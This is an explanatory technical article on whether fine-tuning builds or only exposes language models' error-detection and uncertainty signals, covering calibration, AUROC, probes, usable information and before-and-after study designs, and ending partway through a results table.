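# Did Training Create the Safety Signal? Attributing Gains in AI Error Detection and Uncertainty

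## Error signals, training stages and three explanations of a gain

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers therefore look for an error signal, which is any score from the model, stated in words or computed from its internals, that separates its wrong answers from its right ones. With a decent error signal, a system can decline a question, look up a fact or pass the case to a person. Many papers report that error signals improve after fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples.

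Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) reported a gain of this kind in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*. They asked models from the openly available Qwen2.5 family trivia questions and, in a separate prompt, whether the model could answer each one. They then tuned the models so that the yes or no would match whether the answer was correct, with some reward for correct answers too. The score of the version with three billion weights rose from 0.601 to about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

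The score rose after tuning, but the cause is unclear. The original model already scored above 0.5, so part of the signal predates the tuning. Trivia accuracy also rose, from 36% to 51%, so the two scores cover different sets of mistakes. Training may have built an ability or made existing information easier to access, or the comparison may overstate the improvement.

### The stages of training

A network begins with random weights. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published every stage. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by another 100 billion heavy in mathematics and code. Next-token prediction penalises misplaced probabilities,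 so a base model's probabilities already give some usable indication of its uncertainty before anyone trains it to report uncertainty.

Base models continue text, which is not quite the same as answering questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and scraps of web calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

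Post-training is all training after pretraining, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good responses and the model learns to imitate the responses, still by predicting the next token. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer in each pair as better. The older method fits a separate reward model to those preferences, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the reward without letting the model drift too far from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. For each pair, DPO measures how much each answer's probability has changed relative to a reference copy of the model, then updates the model to widen the difference in favour of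 the preferred answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is commonly the last training stage. The model generates whole answers, a program checks them, for example by testing whether a sum is right or code passes its tests, and the update makes successful answers more likely. None of these objectives rewards admitting doubt when appropriate unless developers build that into the data.

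The fine-tuning a paper studies begins from a saved set of weights, called the starting checkpoint, which has often already been through every stage above. Park and colleagues started from instruction-tuned releases, so their "before" model was already post-trained, and that earlier post-training may have strengthened or hidden its error signal. Ettinger and colleagues released their intermediate checkpoints, along with models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Outsiders can use these to find the stage at which a signal appears.

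Fine-tuning can also leave the original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, training keeps the original weight matrix W₀ frozen and learns an add-on, the product BA of two thin matrices, so the output for an input x changes from W₀x to W₀x + BAx. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, an add-on of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like its starting checkpoint, and removing the add-on later restores that checkpoint. This makes LoRA convenient for before-and-after comparisons. The change is not superficial, though, because even a small add-on in an early layer alters the input to every layer above it.

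### Four ways to read the signal

A model asked "What is the capital of Australia?" might answer Sydney, although the capital is Canberra. A researcher who wants an error score for that answer has four main options, called readouts.

One error signal comes from the **answer probabilities**. If the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.7, its confidence is 0.7 and its error score is 0.3. Longer answers need a correction for length, because each extra token lowers the product of the probabilities. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses the geometric mean, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets 0.6.

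**Repeated sampling** asks the model the same question many times. If it answers "Sydney" seven times out of ten and "Canberra" three times, its confidence in "Sydney" is 0.7. Answers should be grouped by meaning before they are counted, since "Sydney" and "It's Sydney" are the same answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a measure based on raw strings counts paraphrases as uncertainty.

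Sampling measures output consistency, which is how concentrated a model's answers are on one option. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) defines it for multiple-choice questions as 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy (the spread) of the answer distribution and M is the number of options. If a model is asked for Australia's capital with four options and puts 0.7 on Sydney and 0.3 on Canberra, its consistency is 0.56. Consistency is also 0.56 if the two probabilities are swapped, so a model that has firmly learned the wrong capital looks as safe on this measure as one that has learned the right one.

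The third option is **verbal confidence**, the number a model generates when asked how sure it is. This is the only numerical readout that most users can get, and in small models it can be close to useless. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion weights state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In a common variant, the model is asked "can you answer this correctly?" and its confidence is calculated as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Park and colleagues' figures of 0.601 and 0.75 come from this variant.

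The last error signal comes from a **probe**, a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a label from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt). Researchers collect questions, mark the model's answers right or wrong, fit the classifier to the activations, and then apply it to the question about Australia. If the model's weights stay fixed throughout, the classifier is called a frozen probe. *No Answer Needed* (2025) emphasizes that a probe needs only one pass through the network, while sampling typically takes 10 to 20 answers per question. But a probe learns from labels, so some training has gone into the score even when nobody has tuned the model.

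The four readouts often disagree. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with answer probabilities across 30 models. The average question-level correlation was 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports that linear probes scored 0.6 to 0.8 on items where small models' verbal confidence was near chance. Saying that a model detects its errors therefore means little without naming the readout.

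### Ranking and calibration

The 0.601 and 0.75 in the opening example and the linear probes' 0.6 to 0.8 are values of AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one.

Suppose a model gives five answers. The two wrong ones get error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and the three right ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one makes six pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three right answers' scores, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.2 and 0.1 but lower than 0.5. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair counts as half, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher error scores than wrong ones.

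AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 0.05 to every score leaves it unchanged, but calibration depends on their actual values. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual measure is expected calibration error, computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

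A signal can therefore rank perfectly and be badly calibrated. If a model assigns 99% confidence to every right answer and 96% to every wrong one, its AUROC is 1, but none of the answers given 96% are right. Conversely, a model that assigns 60% to all five answers above, three of which are right, is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie.

Rescaling scores without changing their order can improve calibration, but it adds no information about which answers are wrong. Better calibration alone is therefore very weak evidence of better error detection. Post-training also tends to worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that instruction tuning and preference training damage it even while accuracy improves. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that stated confidence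 differed from accuracy by 0.29 on average in instruction-tuned models and 0.19 in base models.

### Construction, access and measurement

**Construction** means that training built a new signal, which is how most readers will understand the headline claim. The tuning examples are labeled right or wrong, and the network could learn from them that, for example, it tends to miss capitals that are not the country's largest city. If construction explains the whole gain, a frozen probe on the starting checkpoint should do little better than guessing, and the signal should emerge during fine-tuning. A placebo run, matched to the real one except that its labels carry no information about correctness, should produce no gain.

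Under the **access** explanation, the starting checkpoint already contained the information, and training made it usable or reportable. A frozen probe on the starting checkpoint should then score nearly as well as one on the tuned model, even where verbal confidence improves greatly. A few training examples should produce much of the gain, and interfering with the older internal signal should severely impair the new behaviour. A placebo run might also recover part of the gain if the model lacked only the habit of reporting in the right format.

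*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives a clear example of access outside error detection. It tested whether models could judge the truth of statements with and without a negation. Probes recovered the truth at or near ceiling in every model, but the answers of several base models did not use this information, and post-training repaired those answers. On another task, telling human-written from AI-written German texts, post-training made the answers worse on average, although probes separated the texts well. Post-training can therefore reduce access as well as improve it, so a weak verbal signal is poor evidence that the information is missing.

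Lambert defends a general version of this idea, which he calls the elicitation interpretation: post-training extracts potential that the base model already has. Elicitation in this sense covers prompting, probes and light training. He expects the interpretation to hold only for lighter training recipes, because base models can learn long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning for error detection is usually light (Yax and colleagues did each of their runs on a single graphics processor), which makes access the more likely explanation at the outset but doesn't settle any particular case.

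Another explanation is **measurement**, where the score changes because the way of measuring it changed. Yax and colleagues report a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.04 before training and 0.73 after. The first figure comes from verbal confidence, and the second from a probe trained together with a LoRA add-on. They note that training and format both differ, and that an untrained probe would output noise. The score can also change because the set of errors changes. In the five-answer example, suppose tuning teaches the model the correct answer to the question it got wrong with an error score of 0.4, and every error score stays the same. The one remaining wrong answer, at 0.9, then scores above all four right ones, so AUROC rises from 0.83 to 1 without any improvement in the signal.

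If measurement explains a gain, the gain should shrink or vanish once the researcher holds the readout, prompt, questions and answers fixed. This explanation is the easiest to test, so it should be tested first. Construction and access are harder to distinguish, partly because the boundary between them is blurry. A network may contain all the information needed for an error signal without having combined it, and whether combining it counts as construction or access depends on how much computation the probe is allowed to do.

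### What depends on the answer

The explanation for a gain matters in practice first because it affects how far the gain generalizes. A model that has learned which topics it fails on should do well on those topics but gain little on new ones, whereas a model that has learned to report a general signal should improve on a wider range of topics but miss the errors that the signal misses. Yax and colleagues found roughly this split. Trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions similar to the training questions, but tracked only output consistency on less similar ones. On unfamiliar questions, then, trained confidence would miss the errors that a model makes consistently.

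Deployed models get updates, and this later training may weaken their error signals. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, taught new facts to seven models and then scored the models' yes-or-no judgement of whether they could answer a question. Accuracy rose in all seven, but AUROC fell in six. The sharpest fall was in the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 0.739 to 0.519, which is barely above chance. Further training on the judgement itself raised that model's AUROC to 0.79. Because the score depends on the yes-or-no reply, the fall could mean that the model lost the information or that it still had the information but no longer expressed it in its reply. The second problem may need only a short retraining, while lost information has to be learned again.

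Reinforcement learning research has already had trouble attributing gains to training. Ettinger and colleagues cite cases in which spurious rewards worked as well as true ones, and others in which fixing the prompt template helped more than the training did. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) lists fine-tuning methods that improve the detection of wrong predictions, but adds that better self-correction may not require fine-tuning at all. If a frozen probe on the starting checkpoint detects errors as well as the tuned model, the tuning method deserves no credit for the detection. It may still deserve some credit for making the signal available to users, who can read a chatbot's stated confidence but cannot attach a probe.

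## Why ordinary pretraining leaves an uncertainty signal

There are theoretical reasons to expect a usable error signal even in a base model, which has had no training in judging its own answers. Pretraining penalises inaccurate probabilities, so a model that has learned its objective well should be roughly calibrated.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave an early sign of this. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and plotted the probability GPT-4 gave each option against how often that option was correct. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Post-training probably did not reduce the model's knowledge, because the two versions did equally well on average on a separate set of multiple-choice exam questions. The finding is now mostly of historical interest because it concerns one model from 2023,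 and OpenAI published two plots with no explanation.

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token, so next-token training acts directly on the probability being measured. Open-ended questions are harder because the same answer can be worded in many ways, and the pretraining objective does not explicitly involve meaning.

### Calibration for answers grouped by meaning

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation of why base models should be calibrated on open questions too. They start from the standard definition of confidence calibration. A classifier spreads its probability over a set of classes, and k* is the class that gets the most. The classifier is confidence-calibrated if

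E[ y(k*) − c(k*) | c(k*) ] = 0,

where c(k*) is the probability it gives to k*, and y(k*) is 1 if k* is correct and 0 if not. This is the ordinary notion of calibration, applied only to the top class. The probabilities of the other classes don't matter.

To apply this to a language model, Nakkiran and colleagues add a function B that sorts every possible response into a class. B can group responses in any way, but the useful grouping is by meaning. The probability of a class is the total probability of all the strings in it. There are too many strings to add up, so they estimate the total by sampling. If 35 of 50 sampled responses mean Sydney, the model's semantic confidence is 0.7. The model is semantically calibrated if, across many questions, its most common meaning is right as often as this confidence implies.

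### The argument from easy gains

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. An easy way to lower that loss is to multiply the probability of every response in the top class by 0.643 on each of these questions, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the top class's probability from 0.7 to 0.6. The loss rises by 0.154 on the 60% of questions where the top answer was right and falls by 0.288 on the 40% where it was wrong, for an average reduction of about 0.023.

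Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal for a set of adjustments if none of them would lower its loss. They consider every adjustment that scales the top class's probability up or down by an amount that depends only on the model's confidence in that class. They prove that, for any model and any grouping of answers, the model is perfectly calibrated in the grouped sense exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for this set.

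They also prove an approximate version, in which the possible reduction in loss is at least proportional to the square of the calibration error. Small errors therefore add little loss. If the model in the example had been 63% confident instead of 70%, correcting it would have reduced the loss by only 0.002, about a twelfth as much. Training therefore provides little incentive to remove the last few points of error.

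The theorem is not about pretraining. To apply it to pretrained models, Nakkiran and colleagues assume that if a simple adjustment would have lowered the loss, the model would have learned it during pretraining. They state this assumption informally and do not prove it, but they cite a theorem by Błasiok and colleagues that gives a similar guarantee for networks slightly larger than those needed to represent the adjustments.

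I think of the assumption as fairly safe, since it doesn't require the model to be anywhere near the best possible one.

Developers also watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it starts to rise. People who train image classifiers often keep training past that point because accuracy is still improving, and some of the resulting classifiers are badly overconfident.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler adjustment, which multiplies every response probability above some threshold by a common factor. If changing the factor slightly from 1 would lower the loss, the model was not at a minimum. This version checks calibration at only one threshold, so it guarantees less.

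The remaining question is which adjustments are easy. A language model generates one token at a time, so it cannot reweight whole responses directly. Take the question about Australia's capital, with 0.7 on Sydney and 0.3 on Canberra. To bring Sydney down to 0.6, the model has to make "Sydney" less likely as a first word and "Canberra" more likely, while "The", which could lead to either answer, should stay where it is. The factor for each token is

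1 + (e^τ − 1) × g,

where e^τ is the size of the adjustment (0.643 here) and g is the probability that the response will end up in the top class if that token comes next. For "Sydney" g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "Canberra" g is 0 and the factor is 1. For "The" g is about 0.7 and the factor is 0.75. Rescaling divides all three by 0.75, which leaves "The" unchanged and moves the other two in the right directions.

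The model therefore needs g, a running forecast of its own answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if a model can compute this forecast, a small extra circuit is enough to make the adjustment. This shows that a network could represent the adjustment, but they leave open whether training would find it.

This leads to the conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Researchers can check this condition without an answer key because the model does not have to predict the correct answer.

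### Testing the conjecture

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used school mathematics problems (GSM8K), mostly competition-level mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models (SimpleQA). Each prompt had five worked examples and asked for a single word or phrase, a full sentence or, for mathematics, step-by-step reasoning. They sampled 50 responses per question and measured a smoothed version of expected calibration error, where 0 means perfect calibration.

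Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Accuracy and calibration error were uncorrelated in these settings, so the weaker models were about as well calibrated as the stronger ones. The results for Qwen3-14B on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the contrast with the other settings:

| Qwen3-14B | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Step-by-step reasoning |
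|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The model with a calibration error of 0.951 must have been almost certain and almost always wrong, because an overconfident model's calibration error cannot be larger than its error rate. The format may be partly responsible. Qwen models often wrote out their working even when asked for one word, and the researchers excluded responses longer than about 15 characters, which could leave an unrepresentative set of answers. The 0.504 for full sentences does not have this problem and is still about twenty times the base model's error.

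Step-by-step reasoning hurt calibration in the base models too, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't forecast its final answer before it has done the working. It made them underconfident. On GSM8K, the most common final answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the 50 samples. On reasoning tasks, an error score based on agreement between samples can therefore flag correct answers as likely errors.

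To find out which part of post-training harms calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two models derived from it, one given supervised fine-tuning and the other given supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning still uses cross-entropy, a proper loss, which a model minimises by giving the true probabilities. DPO lacks this property because it rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

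*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found DPO to be the worst calibrated of the methods it compared. Still, one lineage is weak evidence that a particular training stage is to blame. The abstract of the later conference version by Nakkiran and colleagues attributes the damage to instruction tuning in general, whereas the 2025 abstract named reinforcement learning. Some of the damage is reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used pretrained models to cut one post-trained Llama model's calibration error from 25.2% to 5.4%.

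In the most direct test of the conjecture, researchers trained small LoRA add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, directly from a GSM8K question, the distribution of answers the model would give. Where the add-on learned this well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The result fits the theory, but it rests on 15 combinations of model and response style from one dataset. Most of the cases where the add-on learned poorly involved step-by-step reasoning, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between reasoning and answering immediately.

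A calibrated model's confidence helps detect its errors when that confidence varies between questions. Suppose a calibrated model is 90% confident on half of its questions and 50% confident on the other half. Its confidence then has an AUROC of 0.74 for detecting its own errors, without any training in error detection. A tuned model that reaches 0.74 on the same questions has matched the signal already present in the base model's answer distribution.

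### Usable information

Sampling extracts a signal from the model's answers. Fine-tuning may also change the activations. To tell whether it created a signal there or only made an existing one accessible, researchers need a definition of information that accounts for the method used to read the signal.

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, is useless here because it assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. If a model always gives its most probable answer, the question determines the answer, and therefore whether the answer is right. An unlimited reader could identify every error from the text of the question, so by this measure training could not add information about correctness. More generally, applying any function to a variable X cannot increase its mutual information with a label Y (the data processing inequality).

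Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a limited one. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is allowed to use, such as all linear classifiers. The uncertainty that remains after seeing X is the lowest average log loss that any predictor f in V can achieve:

H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[ −log f[x](y) ]

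Usable information, or V-information, is the improvement over predicting Y without seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as its plain text does. A reader who cannot break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version but a lot from the plain text. Decryption therefore increases usable information without adding any information in Shannon's sense.

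The same thing can happen inside a network. Suppose two activations each take the value +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently, and the model's answer is wrong exactly when they differ. Together they determine correctness, which is one bit of information. A linear probe gets nothing from them, because neither activation nor any weighted sum of the two correlates with correctness. If fine-tuning adds a step that multiplies them, the product is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so a linear probe can now extract the whole bit, even though the mutual information is the same as before.

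Whether fine-tuning created the signal in this example depends on the reader. For a linear probe, usable information rose from zero to one bit, so training constructed the signal. A probe with one hidden layer could have multiplied the activations, so for that reader the signal existed before training. A claim that training built an error signal is therefore incomplete unless it specifies V. An access claim compares two readers. Usable information is already high for a probe in the starting checkpoint, and training raises it for someone who sees only the model's stated confidence. Both comparisons need the same questions and answers before and after training, because otherwise Y changes too.

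Some refinements of this idea fit the attribution problem well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds for a given reader beyond another variable. Here, it would measure what the tuned model's activations reveal about errors beyond what the same probe family could already extract from the starting checkpoint. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed for the probe. A signal that a simple probe finds from a few labelled examples gets a short code, so the measure reflects how easily a probe can extract the signal as well as its final accuracy. Researchers who train models with random rewards also use V-information.

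### What calibrated probabilities leave out

Calibration is a property of groups of answers. If a calibrated model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence each, about 30 are wrong. The theory doesn't imply that the model can tell which 30.

Good calibration can even require errors. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove that a calibrated model must invent some arbitrary facts, meaning facts whose truth it cannot determine from its training data. The problem affects facts that tend to appear only once in that data. They find no similar statistical reason for errors about arithmetic or facts that appear repeatedly. They conclude that good predictors may need post-training to reduce these inventions, so fine-tuning may still be needed even when the uncertainty signal is already present.

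The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the pretraining data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model can be confident in a wrong answer because many people have written it. These confident errors are some of the most important cases for error detection.

A calibrated distribution also doesn't mean that the model can report its doubt. A model that answers "Sydney" in 70% of samples may state it without hedging every time. Nakkiran and colleagues tested only confidence from sampling and left stated confidence for others to study. Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation between stated confidence and answer probabilities, which suggests that a model with calibrated answer probabilities won't automatically state its confidence accurately.

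Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that models can give very different answer distributions for paraphrases of the same question. Sampling one answer from each of six paraphrases gave a better error signal than sampling six answers from one wording. Grouping answers by meaning therefore does not fully solve the problem, because the model's confidence can still depend on the question's wording.

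Long texts are another exception. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of models' own generations with their loss on human text. The two should match, but entropy per step grows as a generation gets longer, and models with 70 billion parameters accumulate this error at about the same rate as much smaller ones. They prove that it is possible to reduce the entropy without raising the loss if one can train a model to predict a text's future entropy. As with step-by-step reasoning, the difficulty is forecasting what the model has yet to write.

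## Before-and-after comparisons and what else changes between them

If pretraining leaves a usable error signal, a paper on fine-tuning has to show that its gain goes beyond that signal. The most common design can't show this. Researchers score a model before and after fine-tuning and attribute the difference to training, which is valid only if nothing but the weights has changed. Usually something else changes too, such as the readout, the prompt, the share of questions the model answers, or which of its answers are wrong.

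### From 0.04 to 0.73

Yax and colleagues tuned ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The five datasets were academic questions with four or ten options, medical exam questions with four, and computer-generated arithmetic questions with four or ten. They held out whole topics for testing, so a model tuned on surgery and pharmacology questions was tested on ophthalmology.

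The training target for each question was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. The tuned networks can only predict this number, so every answer comes from the original weights and the errors are the same before and after tuning.

The researchers did change how they measured confidence. For the "before" score, they asked each starting checkpoint for a percentage, let it generate exactly five tokens, and searched those tokens for a number followed by a percent sign. If they did not find exactly one, the question got no confidence score. Eight of the ten models had been post-trained for conversation, but the prompt was plain text without their chat format. For the "after" score, they used a linear probe on the last layer, trained jointly with a LoRA adapter on up to 108,000 labelled questions.

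The rise in correlation from 0.04 to 0.73 therefore reflects the combined effect of new weights, a new readout and a large set of labels that the first measurement never used. Yax and colleagues point out that most of their findings don't depend on the change of format, because they mainly study what the trained confidence tracks. The problem arises when someone cites the rise as the amount of self-knowledge that training created.

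A probe trained on the frozen starting checkpoint would have been a useful baseline, unlike an untrained one. A run with the same labels and no add-on would have separated the effect of the weights from that of the probe.

The probe's position also matters. When the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway up the network and an add-on of the same size below it, the correlation was 0.55 instead of 0.73. With that setup, the headline gain would have been 0.51.

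### What the trained confidence tracked

The same study contains enough information to estimate part of the missing baseline. On the held-out medical topics, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a correlation of 0.94 with output consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Two quantities that both correlate this strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, by at least

0.94 × 0.81 − √((1 − 0.94²)(1 − 0.81²)) ≈ 0.56.

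Output consistency is computed directly from the starting checkpoint's answer probabilities, so on this test set a readout that needs no training would have correlated with accuracy at 0.56 or higher. The same calculation for four-option arithmetic, where the two correlations were 0.84 and 0.99, gives a minimum of about 0.75. These figures come from one model, but they suggest that the 0.04 mostly reflects a poor way of asking.

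On the academic and medical datasets, trained confidence correlated more strongly with output consistency than with accuracy, by 0.12 on average. On arithmetic, it correlated more strongly with accuracy, by 0.27. Yax and colleagues attribute this difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training data. The held-out arithmetic category, multiplication by a single digit, closely resembles the addition, subtraction and harder multiplication in the training set, while academic subjects such as philosophy and chemistry have less in common. When the researchers gave academic or medical questions to models tuned on arithmetic, the models' confidence went back to tracking consistency.

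One study measured how far each of 38,581 test questions lay from its 100 nearest training questions, using a separate model that places similar texts close together. This distance correlated moderately (0.49) with what confidence tracked, but the result relies on one model's measure of similarity.

The difference matters most for confident errors. On many medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave the correct option almost no probability because it consistently picked the same wrong one. Its trained confidence was far too high on these questions and never fell below 25%, the chance level with four options.

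The correlation with output consistency peaked early in training and then held steady. Accuracy tracking appeared later, and on the academic and medical datasets it never extended beyond the training questions.

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking first-person because the model is reporting a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to an outside observer who has learned from the model's past results which topics it fails on. First-person tracking looks like access to something the starting checkpoint already had, while accuracy tracking looks like construction from the labels. The experiment with the probe halfway up the network supports this distinction. Consistency tracking survived the move, which also makes it unlikely that the probe was simply copying consistency from the output layer. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

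### Four scores instead of two

The missing measurement is easiest to see with an example. The numbers below are invented. A research team reports that fine-tuning raised a model's AUROC for detecting its own errors from 0.55 to 0.80, a gain of 0.25. The first figure comes from the starting checkpoint's verbal confidence and the second from a probe on the tuned model. Suppose the team then measures the other two combinations as well:

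| | Verbal confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Tuned model | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The team can now split the gain between the weights and the readout, but the split depends on which of two paths they take from the top left cell to the bottom right one.

| Order of changes | Due to readout | Due to weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout first, then weights | 0.78 − 0.55 = 0.23 | 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 | 0.25 |
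| Weights first, then readout | 0.80 − 0.76 = 0.04 | 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21 | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning accounts for 8% of the improvement if the change in readout is counted first, and 84% if fine-tuning is counted first. The two changes overlap because each gives access to mostly the same information. If their effects simply added up, the tuned probe would score 0.55 + 0.23 + 0.21 = 0.99. It scores 0.80, so 0.19 of the improvement is available through either change, and whichever is counted first gets the credit for it. Averaging the two orders would assign about 0.12 to the weights and 0.13 to the readout. Those numbers add up to the total improvement but hide the overlap, which is the most informative result in the table.

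Comparing cells that share a readout is better. In the probe column, tuning added 0.02, so nearly all the information a probe can extract was already in the starting checkpoint. In the verbal column, tuning added 0.21, a large improvement for anyone who sees only the model's words. The four scores support an access explanation, in which tuning taught the model to state what its activations already encoded.

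If the frozen probe on the starting checkpoint had scored 0.56 and the other three scores had stayed the same, changing the readout first would attribute 0.01 of the gain to the readout and 0.24 to the weights. Changing the weights first would still attribute 0.04 to the readout and 0.21 to the weights. The two orders nearly agree, which suggests that training constructed the signal. A paper that reported only the scores before and after training, 0.55 and 0.80, would look the same in both cases, so those two scores alone cannot identify the cause.

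All four cells of the grid must score the same answers to the same questions, which takes extra work when tuning changes which answers are wrong. The two probes should have the same form and the same number of labelled examples, and the frozen probe needs controls to show that it isn't learning the task from its labels. Small differences need error bars. On 1,000 questions with 300 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.017, so the 0.02 difference in the probe column could easily be noise.

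### Frozen probes against verbal confidence

An early study, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), came close to filling in this grid. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues had LLaMA-2 and Mistral models, which are now old, answer a set of questions. They graded the answers and compared several ways of estimating whether each one was correct. Some were prompts that needed no training. Three others were trained. The first was a small neural network that read the frozen model's last layer. The second added LoRA so that the layers underneath could adapt. The third also used LoRA but had the model give its verdict as one of two tokens, for yes or no.

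Prompting did badly. On open-ended questions, the best untuned model ranked its errors much less accurately than the worst tuned one. The frozen probe beat the baselines on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required LoRA. About 1,000 graded examples were enough to beat the baselines. This fits an access explanation, because learning a large new ability would probably take more examples.

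The open-ended result is the best evidence here that training constructed the signal, but Kapoor and colleagues probed only the last layer, which mainly serves to choose the next token. Information about correctness may be easier to find in earlier layers, so their frozen probe gives only a lower limit on what the starting checkpoint contained. They also found that a capable model can learn to predict other models' errors without seeing their internals. Some of what the tuned models learned was therefore about which questions are hard and which answers look wrong, rather than about themselves.

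One of their side results shows that calibration can improve substantially with little change in ranking. Adding a penalty that kept the tuned model's predictions close to the original's cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 70.2% to 71.6%.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made the frozen-probe comparison with newer models. Three post-trained models gave their confidence before answering questions from seven datasets covering trivia, mathematics and general exams. The target was the share of correct answers among 100 samples. The prompt told the model to reason about its uncertainty before giving a probability, which allowed a much longer verbal response than the five tokens in Yax and colleagues' study. The linear probe read the average of the activations from all layers, which had worked better in preliminary tests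 than any single layer.

They scored each method with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the target, where lower is better. They also tested a recalibrated version of verbal confidence. For this they used isotonic regression, which learns from labelled questions how to convert each stated confidence into a more accurate one without reversing the order of any two. Averaged over the seven datasets, the Brier scores are:

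| Model | Verbal confidence | Verbal, recalibrated | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 0.184 | 0.098 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.238 | 0.099 | 0.078 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.085 | 0.053 | 0.073 |

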